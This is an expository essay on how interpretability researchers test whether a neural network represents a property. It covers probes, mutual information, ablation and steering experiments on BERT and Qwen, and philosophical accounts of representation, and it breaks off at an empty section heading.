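# Causal role as the test of what a neural network represents

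## What is meant by a representation inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many numerical operations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those operations, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate results mean. Researchers who examine these results often report that the network *represents* something, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the position of a piece on a board, or the mood of a text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model. Such a claim links a pattern of numbers inside the network to a property that is not itself one of those numbers, and it is not obvious what has to be true for the claim to be correct. One answer,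 with roots in the philosophy of mind and a growing experimental literature in machine learning, is that the pattern represents the property only if it plays the right causal role between the network's inputs and its outputs.

### From text to activation vectors

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. Such a list is a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two components. Attention brings in material from the vectors at other positions in the text, and a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey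 of the field, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that come out of the layer below and $h'_\ell$ for those vectors after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) No layer overwrites anything. Each adds to a running total, the residual stream, so the vector at any depth equals the original word entry plus all the additions so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

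An *activation vector* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position while the network processes one input. In the text "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" starts out as the model's stored vector for that word and does not depend on "keys". If the model reliably continues with "are" and not "is", then attention in some layer must have brought in information from the position of "keys" that depends on the subject being plural.

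*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models whose residual stream consists of several parallel vectors at each position, with learned mixing between them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. The experiments that established those techniques mostly used single-stream models.

Any activation vector divides the network into an upstream part, which computes the vector, and a downstream part, which uses it to compute the output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls these the encoder and the decoder. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, write the whole network as $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ computes the internal state and $f_2$ computes the output from it. The researcher chooses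 where to cut. In a 40-layer network, layer 15 is downstream of a cut after layer 10 but upstream of a cut after layer 20. Information can bypass a cut at a single position, because later layers also have access to the vectors at all the other positions they can attend to.

### Directions, vehicles and contents

Researchers look for represented properties in *directions* in the vector space, because looking at one number in the vector at a time seldom works well. Barez and colleagues review the evidence that individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. In addition, no operation in the residual stream gives individual coordinates special standing, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation.

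A direction is a vector $\phi$ of length one, and the *projection* of an activation vector onto it, $\phi^\top h$, measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Adding $2\phi$ to $h$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$, which raises the projection to 4.6, while the projection onto the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ stays at 1.8. Directions are useful because a researcher can change the projection onto one without changing the projection onto any direction perpendicular to it. If the vectors for plural nouns have larger projections onto some direction than the vectors for singular nouns, that direction is a candidate for representing grammatical number. Some properties need a *subspace* of two or more dimensions. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, for example, so a circle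 in a plane would fit them better than a line.

It is an open question how much of a network's activity fits this scheme. Simple linear methods recover many properties from activation vectors, and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour predictably. But there are also well-documented counterexamples, such as quantities spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. A direction is therefore the usual candidate for a representation, but not the only possible one.

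*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard interpretation: if the activation vector has a large projection onto the direction for "furriness", the model is representing the input as strongly involving furriness. The arithmetic yields only the projection, so whoever interprets it has to supply the label "furriness" and give a reason for it.

Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In the example of the nouns, the direction is the vehicle and *plural* is the content. Harding takes the vehicle to be the pattern of activations over a range of inputs, because a single activation vector is informative only when compared with the vectors that other inputs produce.

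Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field badly needs this distinction because researchers use "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive tone. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers. One of those papers describes features as sitting in layers and being connected by weights, but elsewhere uses the word for the parts of a dog that neurons recognise. Writers who use only the internal meaning still disagree about how much it implies. For Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a feature is any subspace, meaningful or not. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both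 predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so calling something a feature already asserts that it would pass a causal test. It is safest to use "direction", "subspace" or "structure" for what is inside the network and "property" for what it may represent, and to keep "feature" only in the set phrase "sparse autoencoder feature", which means a direction found by a particular unsupervised method, whatever it turns out to represent.

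### Probes and interventions

To find out whether an activation vector is related to a property, researchers either read the vector or change it. They read it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the property from activation vectors. For example, they might collect the vectors for ten thousand nouns, train a linear classifier on most of them to tell singular from plural, and test it on the rest. Harding defines a probe as successful if its average error on held-out examples stays below a chosen threshold.

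An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see what else changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) introduces the idea with a small logic circuit. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. Gate $B_1$ gives 1 if the first two inputs match, gate $B_2$ gives 1 if the last two match, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1 the gates give $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so $C = 0$. If we force $B_2$ to be 1, $C$ changes to 1 even though the inputs are the same. Forcing the value cuts $B_2$ off from its own causes, so the change in $C$ can only have come through $B_2$.

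In a language model, the same operation, called *ablation*, might mean deleting the direction for grammatical number from the vector at "keys" and checking whether the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is". *Steering* adds a direction, and an *interchange intervention* replaces a structure's value with the value it takes on a different input. Neuroscientists can seldom intervene so exactly. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that stimulating or silencing nerve tissue often affects a whole region at once, whereas a few lines of code can set any number in an artificial network to any value.

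A well-known study used both tools. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose value predicted, better than any existing system, whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews accordingly. However, Li and colleagues note that later work has raised doubts about the neuron's role in the network's ordinary predictions.

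Decoding information from a layer and intervening on that layer support different conclusions. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's refusals of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a given layer, refusal can be decoded there, but in their view this does not yet justify saying that the model represents refusal there. An intervention on the layer that changes refusals shows that the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it would have the same effect on new kinds of prompts.

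### Two senses of "representation"

In ordinary machine-learning usage, every intermediate activation counts as a representation, so none of this testing is necessary. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this usage to the founders of deep learning, who described it as a stack of modules that each turn one representation of the input into a slightly more abstract one. Taken to its limit, as Baker and colleagues put it, any non-constant function of some data is a representation of that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They do not regard this as a mistake. The loose sense lets engineers ask whether one encoding is more compact or easier to learn from than another without first settling what the encodings stand for.

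In cognitive science and philosophy, the term "representation" is used to explain behavior. A rat turns left in a maze because it represents the food as being on the left, and if it had represented the food as being on the right, it would have turned right. Harding applies this sense of the term to components of a language model, which does not require that the model as a whole believe or experience anything.

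It is a mistake to use evidence for a claim in the loose sense to support one in the explanatory sense. Landau and Keren find this mistake in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models converge on the same representations because they all approach the structure of a single underlying reality. The evidence is that pairs of inputs which produce similar vectors in one model tend to do so in others. This describes how the vectors are arranged relative to one another but doesn't establish what any of them stands for.

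Harding's own example makes the need for the explanatory sense plain. It concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after extra training to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. Suppose that it labels this sentence ungrammatical:

> John danced waltzes across the room.

The sentence is grammatical, so the model's label is wrong. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This is plausible, because "waltzes" is a verb in "she waltzes", and if it were one here, the sentence would have two main verbs with nothing to join them. But the model may instead have rejected the sentence because "danced" seldom takes an object, or because it rejects sentences with rare words in them. All three explanations fit the wrong label, but they differ on what would have happened if the model had treated "waltzes" as a noun. The model would have accepted the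 sentence if the researcher is right, but would still have rejected it if "danced" was the problem.

So the explanation can be true or false only if there is a fact about whether the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The loose sense of "representation" provides no such fact, because in that sense the vector at "waltzes" represents the input whether or not the model processed the word as a verb. A complete record of the model's arithmetic does not settle the question either, because nothing in it is labeled "verb". Harding allows that all explanations of this type may be false, because networks may have no internal states that stand for linguistic properties. That would also be a finding about representation, and reaching it would require knowing what to test for.

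This matters beyond grammar. In another of her invented cases, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient that "he was unwell", and it answers that the doctor was unwell. When "he" is changed to "she", it answers that the patient was unwell. The natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. Engineers who try to remove bias from a model's internal states rely on hypotheses of this form.

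Harding's test requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use that information, and that the activations be capable of misrepresenting the property. Geiger and colleagues describe the underlying idea in causal terms. A vehicle, here a structure inside the network, gets its content from having a suitable place among its upstream causes and downstream effects. Particular inputs set the structure and the structure changes particular outputs, but it has no such connection to other inputs or outputs. For "waltzes", there should be a direction in the activations that has one value when the sentence makes the word a noun and a different value when it makes the word a verb. Switching the value from "verb" to "noun" should change the verdict on John's sentence to "grammatical". The direction should not follow the rarity of the word, or push every sentence towards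 "grammatical" regardless of what is wrong with it.

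## Why carrying information is not enough

When someone claims that a network represents a property, the easiest part to check is whether its activation vectors carry information about that property. If a probe can tell plural nouns from singular ones by their vectors, that is good evidence that the vectors carry information about number. Researchers have often gone further and treated a probe's success as evidence of what the network relies on to do its task. Whether that step is justified depends partly on the meaning of "information", which has an exact definition.

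### What a successful probe measures

Let $Z$ be the property, say whether a noun is singular or plural, and let $h$ be the activation vector. The entropy $H(Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the vector, measured in bits. If half the nouns in a collection are plural, it is 1 bit. If only one in ten is plural, it is about 0.47 bits, because the guess "singular" is then usually right. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. Mutual information is the difference between them:

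$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

It is zero if the vector gives no clue to the noun's number, and it equals $H(Z)$ if the vector settles the matter.

To compute $H(Z \mid h)$ directly, one would need the true probability of "plural" for every possible vector, and nobody has that. A probe gets round the problem. Write $g(h)$ for the probabilities that the probe assigns to the labels, and $L(g)$ for its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label. This loss has two parts:

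$$L(g) = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid h)\,\|\,g(h)\big)\right]$$

The second part measures how far the probe's probabilities are, on average, from the true ones, and it cannot be negative. So the loss is never smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$, and therefore

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L(g)$$

Harding uses this bound to make "carries information" testable. If half the nouns are plural and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.8 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether a noun is plural. On a finite test set, the loss is an estimate. A probe that performs poorly does not show that the information is absent, because the vectors may carry it in a form that this probe cannot extract.

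Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to extract. Processing cannot add information about the input, so the raw text carries at least as much information about its own grammar as any layer computed from it. By this measure alone, a network would gain nothing by processing the text. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, reasoning that a simple probe can succeed only if the network has already made the information easy to extract. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that they should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because an overly complex probe may have learned the task on its own.

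*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a probe could do the computation itself. It discusses Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could identify each square as black, white or blank from the network's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But a probe that recovered the list of moves from the activations, and had learned the rules of Othello during its own training, could work out every square even if the network never did.

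Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that mutual information is also symmetric. If smoke carries information about fire, fire carries just as much about smoke. But a map of a city represents the streets, and the streets do not represent the map, so representation must require more than shared information.

### The argument from explanation

Suppose, then, that a simple probe succeeds, so that the information is both present and easy to read. The case for demanding more than this has three premises:

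1. Researchers posit representations in order to explain behaviour.
2. A state explains a piece of behaviour only if changing the state would have changed the behaviour.
3. A state can carry information about a property even though changing it would make no difference to the behaviour.

It follows that carrying information about a property is not enough for representing it.

The first premise restates the explanatory sense of "represent", and Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes cognitive scientists' practice in the same terms. Harding's "waltzes" case shows how this premise connects to the second, because the proposed explanation of BERT's error is true only if treating "waltzes" as a noun would have changed the verdict.

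A probe can be useful, however, without explaining how a model works. An engineer might want a warning whenever a model is processing a request for medical advice, so that a person can check the answer. The probe then only has to be reliably right, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) make a similar allowance in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* for cases where someone passes a network's vectors to another system. A probe can show what information will be available to that system, regardless of how it got into the vectors.

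This limits the scope of the argument but does not refute it. The engineer can say that the activations carry information about medical requests, and she doesn't need to call it a representation in the explanatory sense. Still, whether the network uses that information may matter to her indirectly, because a correlation the network does not rely on may not persist. When Ravichander and colleagues made a network smaller in one experiment, its accuracy on its own task stayed about the same, but a property irrelevant to that task became harder to read.

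### Explanation by shared structure

A more philosophical objection to the counterfactual premise comes from structural theories of representation. On these theories, a set of internal states represents a domain because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. If that is right, one might explain a network's success by pointing to this match, without saying what would happen if a particular state were different.

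Language models provide candidates for such a match. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Linear probes on the activations for place names recovered positions that closely follow real geography. But Goldstein and Levinstein caution that structure alone doesn't settle which domain the states are about, because several domains can have the same pattern of relations.

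The arrangement of a network's vectors can also match relations between things without the network using that match. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that a relation between vehicles (the internal states that do the representing) represents a relation between things only if some operation in the system exploits the relation between the vehicles. In transformers, attention is such an operation. It compares the vectors at different positions by multiplying them, so the result depends on how the vectors lie relative to one another. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a single running vector and have no step that computes relations between the vectors for separate words. The same arrangement of word vectors could therefore count as a structural representation in a transformer but not in a recurrent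 network.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea also draws the distinction Mallory needs. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, he calls a family of representations organized when similar vehicles carry similar contents, as when similar firing rates in a neuron stand for similar numbers of objects. He argues that writers have conflated this kind of organization with structural representation. An organized family may be useful even if no computation acts on the relations between its vehicles. For example, when similar vehicles carry similar contents, a little noise in a vehicle causes only a little error in the content.

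If Mallory is right, the counterfactual premise still holds, but it applies to relations between states as well as to single states. Moving the vector for one city closer to the vector for another should change what the model does with distances between them. The probes on Llama 2 do not test this. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Yetman describes, comes closer, though it changed only the inputs. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked for names in another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had the wrong name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it fell to 13%. The model's answers evidently depended on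 the relations among the colours, but the experiment could not show which states inside the network were responsible.

### Information that a network does not use

The remaining premise is the factual claim that information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its behaviour. The experiments that supported it date from 2020 and used models that are tiny by today's standards.

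Ravichander and colleagues deliberately made verb tense useless to the networks they trained. The networks learned to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They were trained only on the 69,652 training pairs, from a standard collection of about 393,000 pairs, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences, where always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

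The probes identified tense about equally well after both kinds of training. In one type of network they were right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, and the gap was no more than two percentage points in any of the four types. Experiments with singular subjects and singular objects gave similar results. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on a different task. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the tense probes' accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but whether tense had varied in training still made hardly any difference.

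They also built an artificial task to rule out any influence from earlier training. The network had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, which was always *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence from the network's activations well above chance.

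These networks did not need the property, but they may still have used it, since a network can depend on something that does not help it. Testing use directly requires removing the information and seeing what changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did with BERT.

Their method starts with an ordinary linear probe for a property such as part of speech. The probe reads certain directions in the activation space, and the researchers delete them by projection. With a single direction $\phi$ of length one, the new vector is

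$$h' = h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi$$

Removing the component of $h = (3, 1)$ along $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $h' = (1.44, -1.08)$. Its projection onto $\phi$ is zero, and its projection onto the perpendicular direction is unchanged. The method then trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes the component that probe reads, and repeats until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The final altered vectors go to BERT's word-prediction layer, to measure how often it still gives the right word. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

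Deleting any directions may do damage, so they also deleted equal numbers of random directions as a control. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (subject, object and so on) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
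| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting the directions that encode coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. This is good evidence that BERT's predictions depended on the part-of-speech directions. The evidence is weak for dependency labels, which Elazar and colleagues also count among the properties that matter. To remove these labels, the method had to delete 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

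Probes could find the start and end of a phrase with 85% and 83% accuracy, far above the 59% expected from guessing. Yet when the researchers deleted the information the probes had read, word prediction got very slightly better. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was close to zero. Six properties are too few to support a general law, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that readable information can go unused. Researchers have since found readable but ineffective directions in much larger models.

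This result covers only the deletion of phrase information after BERT's last layer, with the target words visible, so it does not show that BERT has no use for phrases. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the network had already used the phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the target words, as BERT's original training does, deletion after the last layer lowered performance by no more than one to two points, and the middle layers mattered most.

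Deletion can also miss information that the network is using. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network may recover from the loss. When the researchers deleted coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. This is an old problem for counterfactual accounts of causation. If either of two guards would have stopped a thief, removing the one who made the arrest makes no difference to whether the thief is caught. The counterfactual premise therefore has to be qualified to say that a state can explain behaviour if changing it would have changed the behaviour once nothing else could take its place. Experimenters have to look for a backup before they conclude that the information was unused.

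### Where the demand for use comes from

Philosophers had reasons to care about how a system uses its internal states long before anyone trained a probe. According to functionalism, a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its role in the system, meaning its causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes the sufferer cry out and protect the injured part. This view extends easily to representation, so that an internal state counts as a representation because of what it does.

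Fred Dretske explained representation in terms of information. As Goldstein and Levinstein report his definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is certain to be so, given the state and suitable background conditions. A state therefore cannot carry the information that there is a fly when there is none. To allow for error, Dretske tied content to the information a state carries at the end of a learning period, so the state can be wrong afterwards. Jerry Fodor also required representations to have causal powers of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein use this condition to address the worry that a probe has found something the network itself does not use.

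In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation has a consumer, another part of the system (or another creature) whose job is to act on it, and the representation's content depends on how things must be for the consumer to succeed. A honeybee's dance is about the location of nectar because the watching bees must fly there for their search to succeed. In a neural network, the natural candidate for the consumer of an activation vector is everything downstream of it.

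On Shea's theory, as Harding summarises it, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that learning or selection has stabilised. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea also argues for pluralism about what gives a state its content, so one formula need not fit every system.

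All such views face an objection based on the difference between vehicle and content. The numbers in an activation vector cause the output, and the arithmetic is complete without any mention of nouns, so the content seems to have nothing left to explain. Frances Egan has pressed a point of this kind against Shea, who addresses it in his replies to his reviewers in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2019). One answer is that content helps explain behavior by unifying cases that look unrelated at the lower level. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder despite changing obstacles. A neurobiological account of its route would be different on Monday and Tuesday, but on both days the squirrel got there because it represented where the feeder was.

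### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding turns these ideas into tests of her three criteria, which she calls Information, Use and Misrepresentation. A successful probe establishes Information. To test Use, she needs to measure how much information a single activation vector carries. A vector is informative only relative to some way of reading it, so she uses the certainty of a probe's prediction, $-H(g(h))$. With two labels, this is 0 bits when the probe is certain and −1 bit when it gives both labels equal probability.

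An intervention $a$ then reduces the information if

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

for every successful probe $g$ that is a plausible stand-in for the way the downstream layers read the property. The network uses the information if its output gets worse after such an intervention, provided that the intervention leaves information about other properties alone. Harding asks for every plausible probe because nobody knows how the downstream layers do their reading. If those layers are linear, the stand-ins should be linear too, but she regards the full question of which probes qualify as open. For Misrepresentation the test runs the other way: push the probes' verdicts on a particular input towards the truth and see whether the output improves.

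Yetman gives four conditions under which an internal state $R$ of a system represents a feature $z$:

- **Information:** $R$ carries information about $z$, in the sense that their mutual information is greater than zero.
- **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to $z$.
- **Role:** $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

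"Robust" means that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt the behaviour. Yetman deliberately does not require success. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass rose reversed will get lost just as robustly as another person finds the way, and both have a map. Unlike Harding, he therefore sets no condition on misrepresentation. He also objects that her criteria tie each representation to a single task. The map helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it should equally help explain a walk between any other two points in the city.

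Yetman claims that his four conditions are jointly sufficient, so anything that meets them all is a representation. He takes no position on whether they are necessary, and doubts that a strict definition is possible. Harding also says that a pattern represents a property *if* her criteria hold, but adds that philosophers should see them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. In a later version of her paper, she allows experimenters to treat them, crudely, as necessary and sufficient.

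So neither list proves that a state *must* be used to represent. That claim rests on the argument from explanation. Millière and Buckner (2026) take a stronger position in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They report that naturalistic theories of content have converged on requiring both that a state carry information and that the information be used. They regard carrying information as insufficient on its own because a model might encode information that plays no part in its outputs. They also think the two conditions together still leave out the capacity for error.

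### If every cause counted

William Ramsey has the opposite worry, that a causal requirement is too weak. In a neural network, nearly every activation lies on some path from input to output and correlates with something. If that were enough, nearly every activation would be a representation, and calling something a representation would add nothing to calling it a cause. In a passage that Yetman quotes, Ramsey complains that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". In *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2015), he blames this partly on the habit of defining cognition in terms of representation, which encourages people to use the word so broadly that it explains nothing. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey argues in his earlier book that much of what cognitive scientists call representation is closer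 to a receptor or a causal link.

The usual reply is that the effects have to fit the proposed content. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes patterns of activity that merely vary with something of interest from things that play a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Yetman quotes her elsewhere as saying that a change to the representation should change behaviour in "*intelligible ways relating to the putative content*". He gives the example of somebody using a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets and helps dry the floor, but the person is using the paper, not the information. A map with all the streets in the wrong places would soak up the milk just as well, but it would mislead someone walking to Union Station.

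In ablation too, a fall in accuracy may reflect only general damage, and the random deletions in Elazar's experiment show how large such a fall can be. The kinds of error that appear are better evidence. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech, BERT began to fill gaps with words of the wrong kind, such as "rotate" for "and", "say" for "of" and "final" for "a". In 12,700 places where the text had a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT put a noun or a verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it. We would expect these errors from a network that had lost the distinction between parts of speech, but we have no particular reason to expect them from general damage to the vectors.

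Requiring a state's effects to fit its content keeps the notion of representation from being empty, because many states that carry information and have effects will not pass. It is less clear that this requirement should satisfy Ramsey. The current in a doorbell wire carries information about whether someone is pressing the button, and it causes the ringing, which suits the content "someone is at the door". Yet few people would say that the wire explains the ringing by representing a visitor, since "it connects the button to the bell" is a complete explanation. Yetman's requirement of robust behaviour is meant for cases where no such simple explanation is available, as with the squirrel and its feeder. But robustness comes in degrees, so on this view the difference between a representation and a relay is also a matter of degree.

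## Testing what a structure responds to and what it changes

If a direction in a network's activations represents danger, then dangerous inputs should raise the projection onto it, and raising the projection should make the network act more as it does on dangerous inputs. Experimenters usually test these two connections separately. They test the first by changing the input and measuring the structure, and the second by changing the structure and measuring the output.

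### Changing the input

Researchers often start by running a large collection of texts through a model and reading the passages with the largest projections onto the direction. Suppose the top passages describe burglaries, car crashes and overdoses. The labels "danger", "injury", "things people call the police about" and "urgent tone" all fit them. The passages differ from ordinary text in all four ways, so the list cannot show which difference raised the projection. It also leaves out any dangerous texts with low projections.

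A stricter version of this method tests whether a description such as "danger" predicts the projection on new passages. That would reveal the missed cases, but the new passages will usually contain the same correlations as the old ones. Joshi and colleagues classify this kind of evidence as association only, and cite a finding that even random structures can score highly on such tests.

Top passages are more useful for ruling a label out. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including hidden ones. It was right on 39% to 83% of held-out examples, depending on the type of scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that gave the highest readings had little emotional content of any kind. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

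To find out which property matters, an experimenter has to change that property and hold the rest of the input fixed. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the edited one, the quantity of interest is the change in the projection,

$$\phi^\top h(x') - \phi^\top h(x)$$

For grammatical number, $x$ might be "The key to the cabinet" and $x'$ might be "The keys to the cabinet". The experimenter should also make edits that keep the number the same, such as replacing "keys" with "plates", and check that the projection barely changes.

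Any edit that changes a text's meaning also changes its wording. Replacing "key" with "keys", for example, changes the number but also adds a final *s*. The usual remedy is to make the same change of meaning in several ways. "Mouse" and "mice" differ in number but not by a final *s*, so if the projection rises just as much for them, the letter is unlikely to explain the rise. This remedy fails when two properties always change together in the available inputs. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a structure responds to sentiment or to topic requires texts in which one changes and the other does not.

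### Changing the structure

On the output side, the main tools are ablation and steering. The formula for deleting a single direction extends to a subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the new vector is

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^\top h$$

where $\beta = 1$ removes everything that $h$ has in the subspace and $\beta = 0.5$ removes half of it. For steering with a direction $v$, the new vector is

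$$h' = h + s\, n\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $n$ is the typical length of activation vectors at that layer and $s$ is the steering strength. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation vector. A negative strength subtracts the direction.

Ablation tests whether the structure is *necessary* for a behaviour. If the model stops warning people about overdoses once the danger direction is removed, the warnings depended on that direction, at least on the inputs tested. Steering tests whether the structure is *sufficient*. If the model starts warning people about ordinary doses when steering raises the projection onto that direction, a high projection is enough to produce warnings, given everything else the network is doing. An interchange intervention between matched inputs can test either, depending on which input supplies the value and which receives it.

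A structure can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. If two directions each produce warnings, steering with either one will produce them, but removing only one will not stop them. Other structures are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a model might give warnings only when a certain direction marks the message as a request for advice, but adding that direction to a message about gardening would not produce a warning.

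Ablating a direction sets the projection onto it to zero, while subtracting the direction (negative steering) can make the projection negative. If the projection on some input is 2, steering might take it to −3, which could have the same effect on the rest of the network as evidence of safety. A fall in warnings after negative steering is therefore weaker evidence than a fall after ablation that the warnings depended on the direction.

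Both methods need a control for general damage. Deleting an equal number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, may not be a fair comparison. Activation vectors usually extend further along directions found by studying activations than along random ones, so deleting the found directions changes the vectors more. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) therefore matched the size of the change. They worked with two small Qwen models from Alibaba and took eight emotion directions from short texts with emotion labels. For each test text, they deleted a random subspace, measured how much that changed the activation vectors, and then chose $\beta$ so that deleting the emotion subspace changed them by the same amount. They repeated this with 50 random subspaces.

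A probe given only the projections onto the eight directions could tell positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. Removing the emotion subspace lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the matched random removals did. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither figure was statistically reliable. The models' judgements of tweets therefore depend somewhat on these directions, but much less than the probes' accuracy might suggest. Khan and colleagues add that the effect may come from sentiment information that the emotion directions share with other directions.

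Their results show why random controls matter for steering too. They built a direction from the negative emotions to the positive ones and measured how far steering with it shifted the model's preference for the label "positive". At least one of 50 random directions of the same size produced a larger shift. The emotion-based direction outperformed the random ones only after they removed the patterns common in neutral text from it.

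### When removing a structure changes nothing

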